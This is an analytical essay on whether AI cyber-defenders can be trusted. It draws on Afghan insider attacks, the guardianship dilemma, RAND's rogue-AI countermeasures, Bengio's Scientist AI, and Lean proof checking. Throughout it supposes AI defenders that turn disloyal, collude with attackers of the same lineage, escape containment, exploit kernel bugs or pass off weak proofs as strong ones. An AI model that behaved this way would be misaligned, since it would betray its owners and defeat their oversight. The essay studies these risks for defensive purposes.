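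Officials kept changing their estimates of how many attacks involved insurgents. NATO commanders first blamed about 90 percent of the attacks on personal quarrels and cultural differences. General John Allen, who led the coalition, said in May 2012 that infiltrators had carried out about half, then in August that infiltration and coercion together accounted for about a quarter. In early 2013, analysts found some tie to insurgents in about half of the previous year's attacks. Long War Journal thought the Taliban's role was far larger than NATO admitted. The Taliban made its role harder to determine by claiming attacks it had not organized.

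Two cases show how different the attackers could be. In October 2012, a man who had worked for the Afghan intelligence service for eight years blew himself up at one of its offices, killing two Americans and four Afghans. He had moved his wife and children to Pakistan the week before. A year later, an Afghan soldier wounded two NATO troops in a gunfight after coalition soldiers tried to take a confiscated laptop from him, and the Taliban denied involvement. A background check at recruitment could not have found a plan for the second attack, because the dispute behind it had not yet happened. Similarly, an audit before deployment can find an aim an AI defender already has, but not one it acquires later through further training or an attacker's instructions.

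Attackers may also have copied one another. Of the 37 attacks in the first nine months of 2012, 17 came within 48 hours of an earlier one. If attacks had occurred at random and at a steady rate, only about nine would have. The summer peak explains part of the difference, and the Department of Defense had no hard evidence of copying. But men in different units, with no common commander, could have attacked in the same week because they had heard the same news.

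### Vetting, armed guards and the September limits

Afghan recruits already had to pass an eight-step check that included letters from tribal elders, a criminal record search, a drug test and biometric registration. In 2012 the Afghan government added an interview by a four-person panel for army recruits, and the authorities began to re-examine more than 16,000 members of the local police. These checks took so many resources that the authorities slowed the training of new local police. An American officer told The Washington Times (2013) that the rush to build a large army had made thorough vetting difficult. Better vetting would have slowed the army's growth when the coalition's departure date was already set.

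The coalition also assigned some of its own soldiers as "guardian angels", who stood armed watch while their colleagues worked with Afghans. Allen ordered all his troops to carry loaded weapons at all times. An armed guard could stop an attacker whatever his motive, without anyone having to identify him in advance, as vetting required. But a soldier standing guard was not training anyone, and a trainer who brought an armed guard to every meeting made his distrust obvious. In late 2013 the Department of Defense reported that the precautions were still using up resources and slowing units down.

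In early September 2012, the coalition's commander temporarily reduced operations while units that worked with Afghans reviewed their protection. He was also worried about unrest over *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video. About 90 percent of operations were back to normal by the end of the month, so the direct loss of training was probably modest. The Taliban still treated the reduction as a victory, and its spokesman boasted that its fighters had managed to "create mistrust among the enemy forces".

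Mistrust could make loyal Afghans less useful too. In August 2012, a gunner on an Afghan army convoy killed two coalition soldiers from a passing convoy. The other Afghan soldiers reportedly lowered their weapons because they feared the coalition would shoot them. A hospital that discovered one disloyal AI defender might likewise disconnect several loyal ones during an attack because it could not tell them apart quickly enough.

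### Why the attacks fell

By the autumn of 2013, the coalition had suffered nine insider attacks that year, compared with 35 over the same period in 2012. Officials partly credited better vetting and more controlled training. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why insider attacks are down in Afghanistan* (2013) also reports that Afghans carried weapons around American troops less often.

But the coalition was also shrinking. It had about 140,000 troops at its peak in 2011 and about 100,000 when Bill Roggio, managing editor of Long War Journal, told the International Business Times that attacks would probably decline simply because coalition and Afghan forces would work together less. He thought the important question was whether attacks would fall in proportion to the withdrawal.

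The coalition's other losses give a rough way to answer him. Judging by the shares in the table, its deaths from all other causes fell by a little over 60 percent between 2012 and 2013. If insider deaths had fallen at the same rate, 2013 would have had a little over 20 instead of 14. By this measure, most of the improvement came from the coalition doing less, and the precautions may explain the rest. The measure is crude, since a soldier could avoid roadside bombs and still spend every day with Afghan trainees.

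Attacks on the Afghan forces by their own members, however, rose from 20 between April and September 2012 to 33 in the same months of 2013, and the deaths they caused rose from 38 to 71. By then Afghans were leading 95 percent of conventional operations. The number of men willing to attack their own side may not have fallen, and some who would have shot a foreign trainer may have shot an Afghan comrade instead because he was easier to reach.

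The timing of the decline in attacks doesn't show what caused it either. Attacks dropped sharply in September 2012, when the coalition had only just introduced many of the new measures. The limits on joint operations could explain that drop, but some decline was likely anyway after a month as bad as August. The coalition could have separated the causes only by leaving some units without guardian angels, the soldiers assigned to watch over their comrades, and no commander could have justified that to the soldiers in those units.

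### The guardianship dilemma

Unlike the coalition, which had to worry about individual attackers, a ruler has to worry that a whole army will turn. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Scholars usually conclude that dangerous enemies make coups more likely, because they force a ruler to build a stronger army.

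McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this overlooks the enemy, who is still there after a coup and whom the general who seized power must then fight himself.

The model has a ruler and a general. Holding power is worth 1 to either, and death or prison is worth 0. The ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, *s*, is his competence multiplied by those resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which lowers his payoff by *c* whether or not it succeeds. Afterwards, whoever is in power faces an outside enemy of strength *T*.

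Each side's chance of winning a fight is its own strength divided by the total strength of both sides. The ruler's personal guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and the general beats the outside enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If his position under the ruler is worth *w* to him, loyalty gives him an expected *ws*/(*s* + *T*). A rebel has to win both fights, so a coup gives him

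[*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*.

He stays loyal if loyalty is worth at least as much to him as a coup, which works out to

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − *w* − *c*].

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *w* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3. A general of strength 4 is then loyal only if the enemy's strength is at least 3.3. Against an enemy of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.2 to him and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.1, because a coup would still subtract the full *c* from his payoff and he would have an even chance of losing the prize to the enemy.

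A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can therefore always prevent a coup. Against an enemy of strength 4, she can safely give the general the full strength of 4. Against an enemy of strength 1, she would like to give him 3, but that would tempt him to stage a coup, so she keeps him loyal by stopping at about 2.2. This lowers her chance of beating the enemy from 75 percent to 69 percent.

The ruler faces a dilemma when only the general knows how strong the enemy is, which is plausible because studying enemies is his job. If she prepares for the weak enemy and the strong one comes, her army is loyal but has only a 35 percent chance of winning, where a stronger army would have had 50 percent. If she prepares for the strong enemy and the weak one comes, the general attempts a coup, which has a nearly 80 percent chance of succeeding. She can hedge by making him slightly weaker than the strong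 enemy requires, but she can't remove both dangers. In the model, coups come from the difference between what the ruler and the general believe about the threat, and a severe threat that both can see makes the general more loyal.

McMahon and Slantchev point to statistical studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when a threat is obvious. They acknowledge that other explanations fit those findings, such as an army at war having fewer opportunities to plot.

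The model also implies that a ruler should hire the ablest general available and control him by limiting his resources, since an incompetent general would waste them. Saddam Hussein seems to have done something like this after the Iran–Iraq War. Of 27 senior commanders from the war's last two years, he kept 11 in their posts and promoted 8. For a hospital, the equivalent would be choosing a capable AI defender and restricting its permissions. But the model assumes that a general can't get more resources than the ruler gives him, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped a test environment meant to contain them.

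### Whether a strong attacker would keep an AI defender loyal

Suppose an AI defender is considering seizing control of a hospital's network for its own purposes. If it did, it would still have to keep intruders out, just as the general would still have to fight the enemy. A dangerous intruder would therefore give it a reason to leave the hospital in charge, at least until the attack was over.

This reason is weaker if the defender gains little from its service. A general has pay and rank to lose, but a misaligned defender may get almost nothing it values from protecting a hospital. If *w* is 0 instead of 0.25 in the example, the enemy's strength must be at least 6.7, twice the previous minimum, to keep the general loyal.

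The hospital also struggles to judge the threat because it learns about attacks mainly from the defender. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's. The hospital could improve its estimate by comparing the defender's reports with government warnings and other hospitals' experience, or with the findings of a second defender from a different training lineage. That would help it decide when the defender needs more permissions and when to take them back.

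Better information would not help if the defender could join the attacker. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general can only serve or rebel. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also betray a ruler by declining to fight an uprising or rebellion. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the old regime. In Paine's account, a competent army is reliably loyal only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite.

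The effect of a strong enemy in the example reverses if the general can stand aside in return for a place in the new regime. Loyalty is worth 0.2 to him against an enemy of strength 1, 0.125 against one of strength 4, and about 0.06 against one of strength 12. The strongest enemy can win him over with the smallest offer, because he expects to lose if he fights.

The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, urged Afghan soldiers and police to change sides, and the movement promised support and sanctuary even to attackers with no previous connection to it. One soldier who killed a Slovak at Kandahar Airfield in 2013 escaped from detention with his supervisor's help, and the Taliban said that both men had joined it. The offer meant that a man who turned on the coalition did not have to face the Taliban as an enemy afterwards, but it did not make defection inevitable, since most Afghan soldiers and police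 did not attack their partners.

An AI defender might likewise have little to fear from an attacker of the same training lineage that shared its hidden aim, or from one it had made a credible deal with. An attacker that intended to delete everything on the network, including the defender, would be more like Paine's radical movement, and even a misaligned defender would have reason to fight it. The hospital would need to know which kind of attacker it faced before relying on the danger to keep its defender loyal.

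## RAND's study of using AI against a rogue AI

If a rogue AI had copied itself onto machines all over the world, everyone would need help at once, and governments would have to decide whether to send AI defenders after it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, compared three last resorts for that situation: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI. He chose them because each might work worldwide, and the United States might be able to use it at short notice without other countries' help. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks a full strategy would probably need them.

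### Last resorts that need no AI

Nuclear warheads exploding high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimeter long, which could ruin small components in many devices. But one warhead would produce at least three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers would mistake the explosions for a first strike unless they were warned in advance.

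Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that machines use. Nine of the 12 organizations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting how traffic is routed would require control of nearly all the largest networks, most of them probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Closing the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic without ending it.

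A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without the internet to organize the work. Smaller emergency brakes don't avoid the need for AI defenders either, because the ones AI companies are building use AI to detect problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### Digital vermin

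Vermeer's third option is for governments to release what he calls tool AI, narrow models with little or no agency, after the rogue AI has appeared. One kind, digital vermin, would hinder the rogue AI indirectly by copying itself onto the same machines and using up their processing time on useless calculations, much like malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation and "went feral".

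The vermin would need to break into machines and stay there. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could, because the rogue AI would presumably have the same ability, but the assumption would fail if the rogue AI had secured its machines against other intruders. The vermin would also have to modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures, which he considers uncertain. Ideally they would have an off switch to use after the crisis, but Vermeer would do without one if necessary, since the rogue AI might find it and use it.

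Digital vermin, which are programs that copy and modify themselves, are almost a defender that nobody has to trust, because they make no reports and engineers could check whether they were working by measuring how much processing time they took. But they are subject to natural selection, which favors copies that the off switch fails to stop. If the switch stopped all but 1,000 of a million copies, the survivors could repopulate the same machines, and the switch would probably fail to stop most of their descendants too. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way, without any intent. The vermin would also slow down other software on the infected machines, including a hospital's.

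### Hunter/killer AI

The other kind of tool, hunter/killer AI, would search infected machines for the rogue AI and delete it. Like the vermin, it would have to break into machines and stay there. It would also have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control or sharing human aims, and Vermeer is unsure that it could do both. It may lose if it has to wait for permission and the rogue AI doesn't. Giving it as much independence as the rogue AI would improve its chances but leave its owners with little control over it.

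The hunter might have far more computing power than the rogue AI. A government could give the hunter whole data centers, whereas the rogue AI would probably have to steal processing time from scattered devices while their owners tried to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this might compensate for the restrictions on the hunter, if more computing power does make an AI more capable. How much it compensates depends on how quickly capability grows with computing power. Suppose the restrictions halve the hunter's effectiveness, but it has ten times as much computing power as the rogue AI. If effectiveness grows in proportion to computing power, the hunter is still five times as effective. If it grows only with the square root, the hunter is about 1.6 times as effective, which is a small advantage over an opponent that has already spread worldwide. If the rogue AI had taken over a leading company's data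 centers, the hunter might have no advantage.

A hunter AI that defeated the rogue AI would have access to every machine it had cleaned. Its owners would have replaced one worldwide AI with another that had proved better at fighting, and they would then have to rely on it to remove itself.

The rogue AI might also turn the hunter against its owners. Vermeer warns that tool AI could have vulnerabilities for a rogue AI to exploit. A hunter would be especially exposed because it would work on machines the rogue AI already controlled, where anything it read might contain planted instructions. In a crisis, developers would have little time to train a new model and would probably adapt the strongest one they had. That model might share a training lineage, and perhaps a hidden aim, with the rogue AI. If the hunter changed sides, the rogue AI would gain the use of the data centers that the owners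 had given the hunter.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, with tool AI first, limits on the internet next and the electromagnetic pulse last. The tool AI would need the network to reach infected machines, and its owners would need the network to recall it. He considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two options, which do poorly in his analysis, but still calls it "highly speculative". He concludes that governments should plan together and try above all to prevent such a crisis.

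### What officials asked for

RAND has also simulated such a crisis in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play senior members of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with a total of 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first part, a cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

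In every run, participants wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to identify the attacker quickly, because the best responses to different attackers conflicted. An attack by China might require the United States to mobilize its forces near Taiwan, but an attack by a rogue AI would require it to work with China to lock down networks. Participants therefore wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. In one run, they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications and asked for a separate system they could trust. They also wanted backups for critical services such as finance, food and health care.

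In every run, at least some participants thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying these quickly. Officials in a hurry would be tempted to skip checks on a defender's alignment. Participants also asked for a team that could analyze AI models quickly, mainly to understand the attacker. The same team could examine possible defenders and, once it knew where the attacker came from, rule out models with the same lineage. But participants noted that most AI expertise is in private companies. The government might have to depend on the company that had built the attacker, as Hugging Face later accepted help from OpenAI.

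### Whether a defender can be too narrow to have aims

Vermeer's definition of tool AI suggests a way to avoid worrying about loyalty, since a defender too narrow to have aims of its own can't defect. For example, a virus scanner that compares files with a list of known malware may miss an intruder, but it has no aims that could lead it to help one. A hunter, however, has to plan, because it must adapt to an opponent that is hiding and fighting back. Calling it a tool does not remove the risk that it will plan for something its owners don't want.

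In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Such a tool would have to lack at least one of them. A virus scanner has very little intelligence. A very intelligent system that could only answer questions would have few affordances, though it could still influence the people who read its answers.

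Developers can make an agent safer by restricting its knowledge to a single field, such as driving cars. This may work less well for an AI defender, because the hacking skills its job requires are the same ones it would need to escape its owner's restrictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that even narrow AIs could collude. They also mention that developers can make a narrow model by distilling a general one, but distillation can pass on the general model's tendencies along with its skills.

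### The Scientist AI

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building an intelligent system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. It would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate each theory's probability. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

Most language models begin by learning to continue text as a person might, and people have goals and sometimes lie. The Scientist AI would treat the same text as evidence. If a document states that a server is secure, the system would record only that someone wrote this, then estimate how likely it is to be true based on all its other information, including the writer's possible motives. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to pursue a plan.

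The system would also favor simple theories. Each additional bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so a hidden agenda that takes ten bits to describe would make a theory's initial probability 1,024 times lower. The agenda would probably also make the theory fit the data worse. Bengio and colleagues think this makes hidden goals unlikely, but they say the question needs more research.

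The proposed Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if the probability was too high. Suppose an agent hunting a rogue AI is about to delete a program from a hospital server. The program could be the rogue AI in disguise or the software that runs the ventilators, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. A model that had settled on the first explanation might approve the deletion. The Scientist AI would weigh both, put the chance of harm at about 50 percent, and block the deletion.

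Bengio and colleagues expect a full Scientist AI to take time to build, so in the short term they plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. A guardrail built from the hunter's own base model might miss the same things the hunter misses.

### Progress since 2025

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the idea. In July 2026, LawZero released a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. Its main new requirement, consequence invariance, is that training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it answers. The system can still learn to predict those consequences, but it has no incentive to bring them about.

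The central result puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that random starting settings could produce are grouped by how well they satisfy the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

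Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plot requires 40 such underestimates and that a random predictor has an independent 50 percent chance of making each one. The chance of all 40 is about one in a trillion. If training could multiply that chance by no more than a million, it would still be only about one in a million.

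This depends heavily on *C* being small. The 40 errors might have a single cause, just as one misunderstanding made several of Knight and Leveson's programs fail together. If training happened to favor that cause, the errors would appear together far more often than if they were independent. Bengio and colleagues include such accidental effects in *C* and argue that consequence invariance should keep them small, but they have not measured *C* in a trained system. They also have no finished algorithm for one important component, the method for sorting facts from claims, though they describe what it must do.

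LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection and other hostile questions, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built around a predictor. An AI defender would face most of these problems. For example, attackers would choose much of what it read, and a country would probably run many copies of it.

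### Whether a safe defender could win

Vermeer's doubt about the hunter also applies to the Scientist AI, because a defender limited enough to be safe may be unable to defeat a rogue AI. The Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, so it needs another program to remove an intruder from a network. It can only advise that program or block its actions. Each check also takes time, a delay the rogue AI wouldn't face.

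Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might get around it. To supervise the strongest hunter, LawZero would therefore need a predictor that could match it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says critics worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

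A simple limit on the chance of harm would sometimes stop a defender when it was most needed. Suppose a hospital faces a 50 percent chance of disaster if the defender does nothing and a 10 percent chance if it disconnects a server. A guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1 percent chance of disaster would block the disconnection. The 2026 design avoids this problem by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, so it needs good estimates of both. Those estimates are hardest to make during an unfamiliar attack.

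A guardrail that blocks harmful actions also does little about harmful inaction. If a disloyal hunter found a copy of the rogue AI on a machine and left it alone, the guardrail would have no proposed action to judge. The hunter's owner could separately ask the Scientist AI how likely it was that the machine was still infected. An honest answer would be valuable, since the owner would otherwise have to rely on the hunter's report. But the Scientist AI would need evidence from the machine, and the hunter or the rogue AI might have altered that evidence.

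Consequence invariance could also make the system slower to adapt. An ordinary defender might learn during an attack by repeating whatever seemed to work. LawZero's predictor could not learn from the consequences of its answers in this way. Developers could include those consequences as ordinary data in a later round of training, but the rogue AI might have changed its methods by then.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue system, and they wanted to use the Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone could build one. Wiblin says Bengio has since extended the design and believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees". LawZero says agents are part of its current research. If the extension works, it would answer much of the objection about weakness, but the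 July safety case does not cover it.

### Weighing the attack against the defender

Until someone builds such a system, governments and companies have to compare the danger from attackers with the danger from their own AI defenders. The following formula and its figures are only illustrative.

Let *a* be the chance of a major attack in a given year. The attack succeeds with probability *u* if there are no AI defenders, *g* if they are loyal and *b* if they are disloyal. Let *d* be the chance that the defenders are disloyal given that an attack is under way. If there is no attack, they are disloyal with probability *e*, and disloyal defenders then cause a disaster by themselves with probability *h*. The yearly risk of disaster is

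without AI defenders: *au*

with AI defenders: *a*[(1 − *d*)*g* + *db*] + (1 − *a*)*eh*.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 percent. An attack succeeds 50 percent of the time without AI defenders, 10 percent with loyal ones and 90 percent with disloyal ones. When there is no attack, the defenders are disloyal 5 percent of the time, and disloyal defenders have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Without AI defenders, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent.

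If the defenders are also disloyal 5 percent of the time during an attack, the risk with them is only 2.3 percent, less than half as high. But if 60 percent are disloyal during an attack, the risk is 6.7 percent, and the owner would be safer without them. The two risks are equal when

*d* = [*u* − *g* − *eh*(1 − *a*)/*a*] / (*b* − *g*),

which is about 39 percent with these figures.

The owner therefore needs to know how likely the defenders are to be disloyal once an attack begins. They behave the same way in quiet times in both examples, so the owner can't tell from that behavior which example is closer to the truth. Disloyalty could be much more common during an attack if, for instance, the defenders and the attacker had inherited the same hidden aim.

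The owner can also misjudge the risk by relying on an average. If the defenders are disloyal 60 percent of the time during attacks and 5 percent of the time otherwise, they are disloyal 10.5 percent of the time overall. An owner who used 10.5 percent for both situations would calculate a risk of 3.7 percent and keep the defenders, although the true risk was 6.7 percent.

The more likely an attack is, the stronger the case for AI defenders, but even if an attack were certain, the break-even chance of disloyalty would rise only from 39 percent to 50 percent. If the chance of an attack were 2 percent, the defenders would not be worth having even if they were perfectly loyal during attacks, because their disloyalty at other times would do more harm than they prevented.

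An owner could remove the risk the defenders pose when there is no attack by keeping them switched off until one began, as governments would with Vermeer's tools. With a 10 percent chance of attack, this would raise the break-even figure to 50 percent. But the owner would have to detect the attack without the defenders' help and rely on systems that had never run on the live network.

The break-even figure also depends on how well the owner could manage without AI defenders. Preparing services to run without AI might, for example, reduce an attack's chance of success when there are no AI defenders from 50 percent to 30 percent. If nothing else changed, the owner should then accept AI defenders only if their chance of being disloyal during an attack was below about 14 percent.

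## Machine-checked proofs and tested patches

The chance that an AI defender is disloyal matters less if its owner can check its work. If a machine factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, whatever the machine's aims. A checkable output is one that people can confirm is correct without trusting the system that produced it. How much an owner can safely ask of an untrusted defender depends on how much defensive work produces checkable outputs.

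### How a proof checker works

Mathematical proofs come closest to being checkable without trusting their author. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, an author states a theorem and then gives a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result depends only on the steps, so it doesn't matter whether a trusted mathematician or a misaligned AI wrote the proof.

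People can therefore use proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At 500 lines an hour, reading the proof's 13 million lines would take about 13 years of full-time work.

The kernel has to be correct, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding its bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a necessary check missing from the kernel. An independent checker called Nanoda made that check, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, so it accepted the disproof too. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model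 had seen a report of the Nanoda bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers, because he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura reported some contrary evidence. OpenAI had used a security model to search the Lean kernel for more mistakes, and Nanoda, a second checker, caught every mistake the model found.

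Lean now comes with four extra proof checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked Claude's proof. A disloyal model would therefore also have needed a bug in the official kernel to get a faulty checker past people. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on the checker, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

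An author can also make a bad proof look valid without getting the kernel to accept it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug outside Lean's kernel to display check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. An owner who receives a proof from an untrusted defender should therefore export it and run the checkers on a separate machine.

### What Lean settled about Anthropic's lattice attack

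On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. Lattice cryptography is designed to withstand future quantum computers and rests on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Lattice cryptography is a good test of how far people can rely on an untrusted author, because a model with hidden aims might lead people to abandon a sound standard or keep using a weak one. About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare already uses one lattice standard, ML-KEM.

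Anthropic also published Lean versions of the proofs. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Lean confirmed that the proofs establish the results as formally stated. That rules out a false step, accidental or deliberate. But only AI models had checked those formal statements against the papers.

Comparing a formal statement with its author's description matters because a proof checker doesn't test whether the two match. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a natural way to write it in Lean also allows zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code didn't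 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar check of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

A disloyal author could do the same thing deliberately, proving something weak and labeling it as something impressive. To catch this, people have to read the statement and every definition it uses, though they can skip the proof. Even that can be a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of a much older theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement and had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked them all.

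Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in the written paper, so checking one does not confirm the other. This matters to a mathematician who wants to understand the argument, but an owner who only needs to know that a result is true can ignore the written proof, as long as the formal statement expresses that result correctly.

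Lean also left open whether the attack endangered anyone. Its running time has the form

*n*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = 2^(*c* (log₂ *n*)²),

where *n* measures the size of each structured piece of the lattice and *c* is a constant once the number of pieces is fixed. ML-KEM and a related standard, ML-DSA, use *n* = 256, so log₂ *n* is 8 and the attack takes about 2^(64*c*) operations. If *c* were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴, a number that large organizations can manage on ordinary computers. If *c* were 20, it would be 2¹²⁸⁰, which nobody will ever manage. A theorem about how the running time grows would be equally true in both cases.

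The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that received the results two weeks before publication, had to work out how much computation the attack would require. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack "galactic" because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding pieces.

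The panel also expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it recommended that organizations continue moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they can support. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose their data by changing systems in a hurry. These are judgments about what researchers will discover and how engineers behave, so no proof could have replaced them. The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs. A misaligned model could have inflated that estimate to make the standards look safer, but other cryptographers can redo it.

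### Software that comes with a proof

Engineers can apply the same method to programs. They write a specification, a precise description of what the program must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Writing the specification is harder than it sounds. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

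The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what all other programs on a machine can do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

The US defense research agency DARPA tried this approach on real vehicles from 2012 to 2017 in its HACMS program. In one trial, engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Little Bird, an uncrewed helicopter, so that seL4 kept the parts of the software separate. They then gave a team of professional hackers control of one part, which had no role in flying the aircraft, and six weeks to reach the rest. The hackers could crash the part they controlled but never broke out of it.

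A disloyal AI defender would also start inside the system. A hospital could keep its defender in a similar compartment, where it could read copies of the network logs but not reach the machines that run the ventilators. If the proof covered every way out of the compartment, the defender's intelligence would not help it escape.

Proofs usually don't cover everything an attacker could exploit, however. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. None was in the protocols that had been proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the operating system and the network, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about things like the maximum size of a message. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. One tool reported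 success when the program that was supposed to check the proof had crashed. An intelligent attacker would presumably look for bugs in these places.

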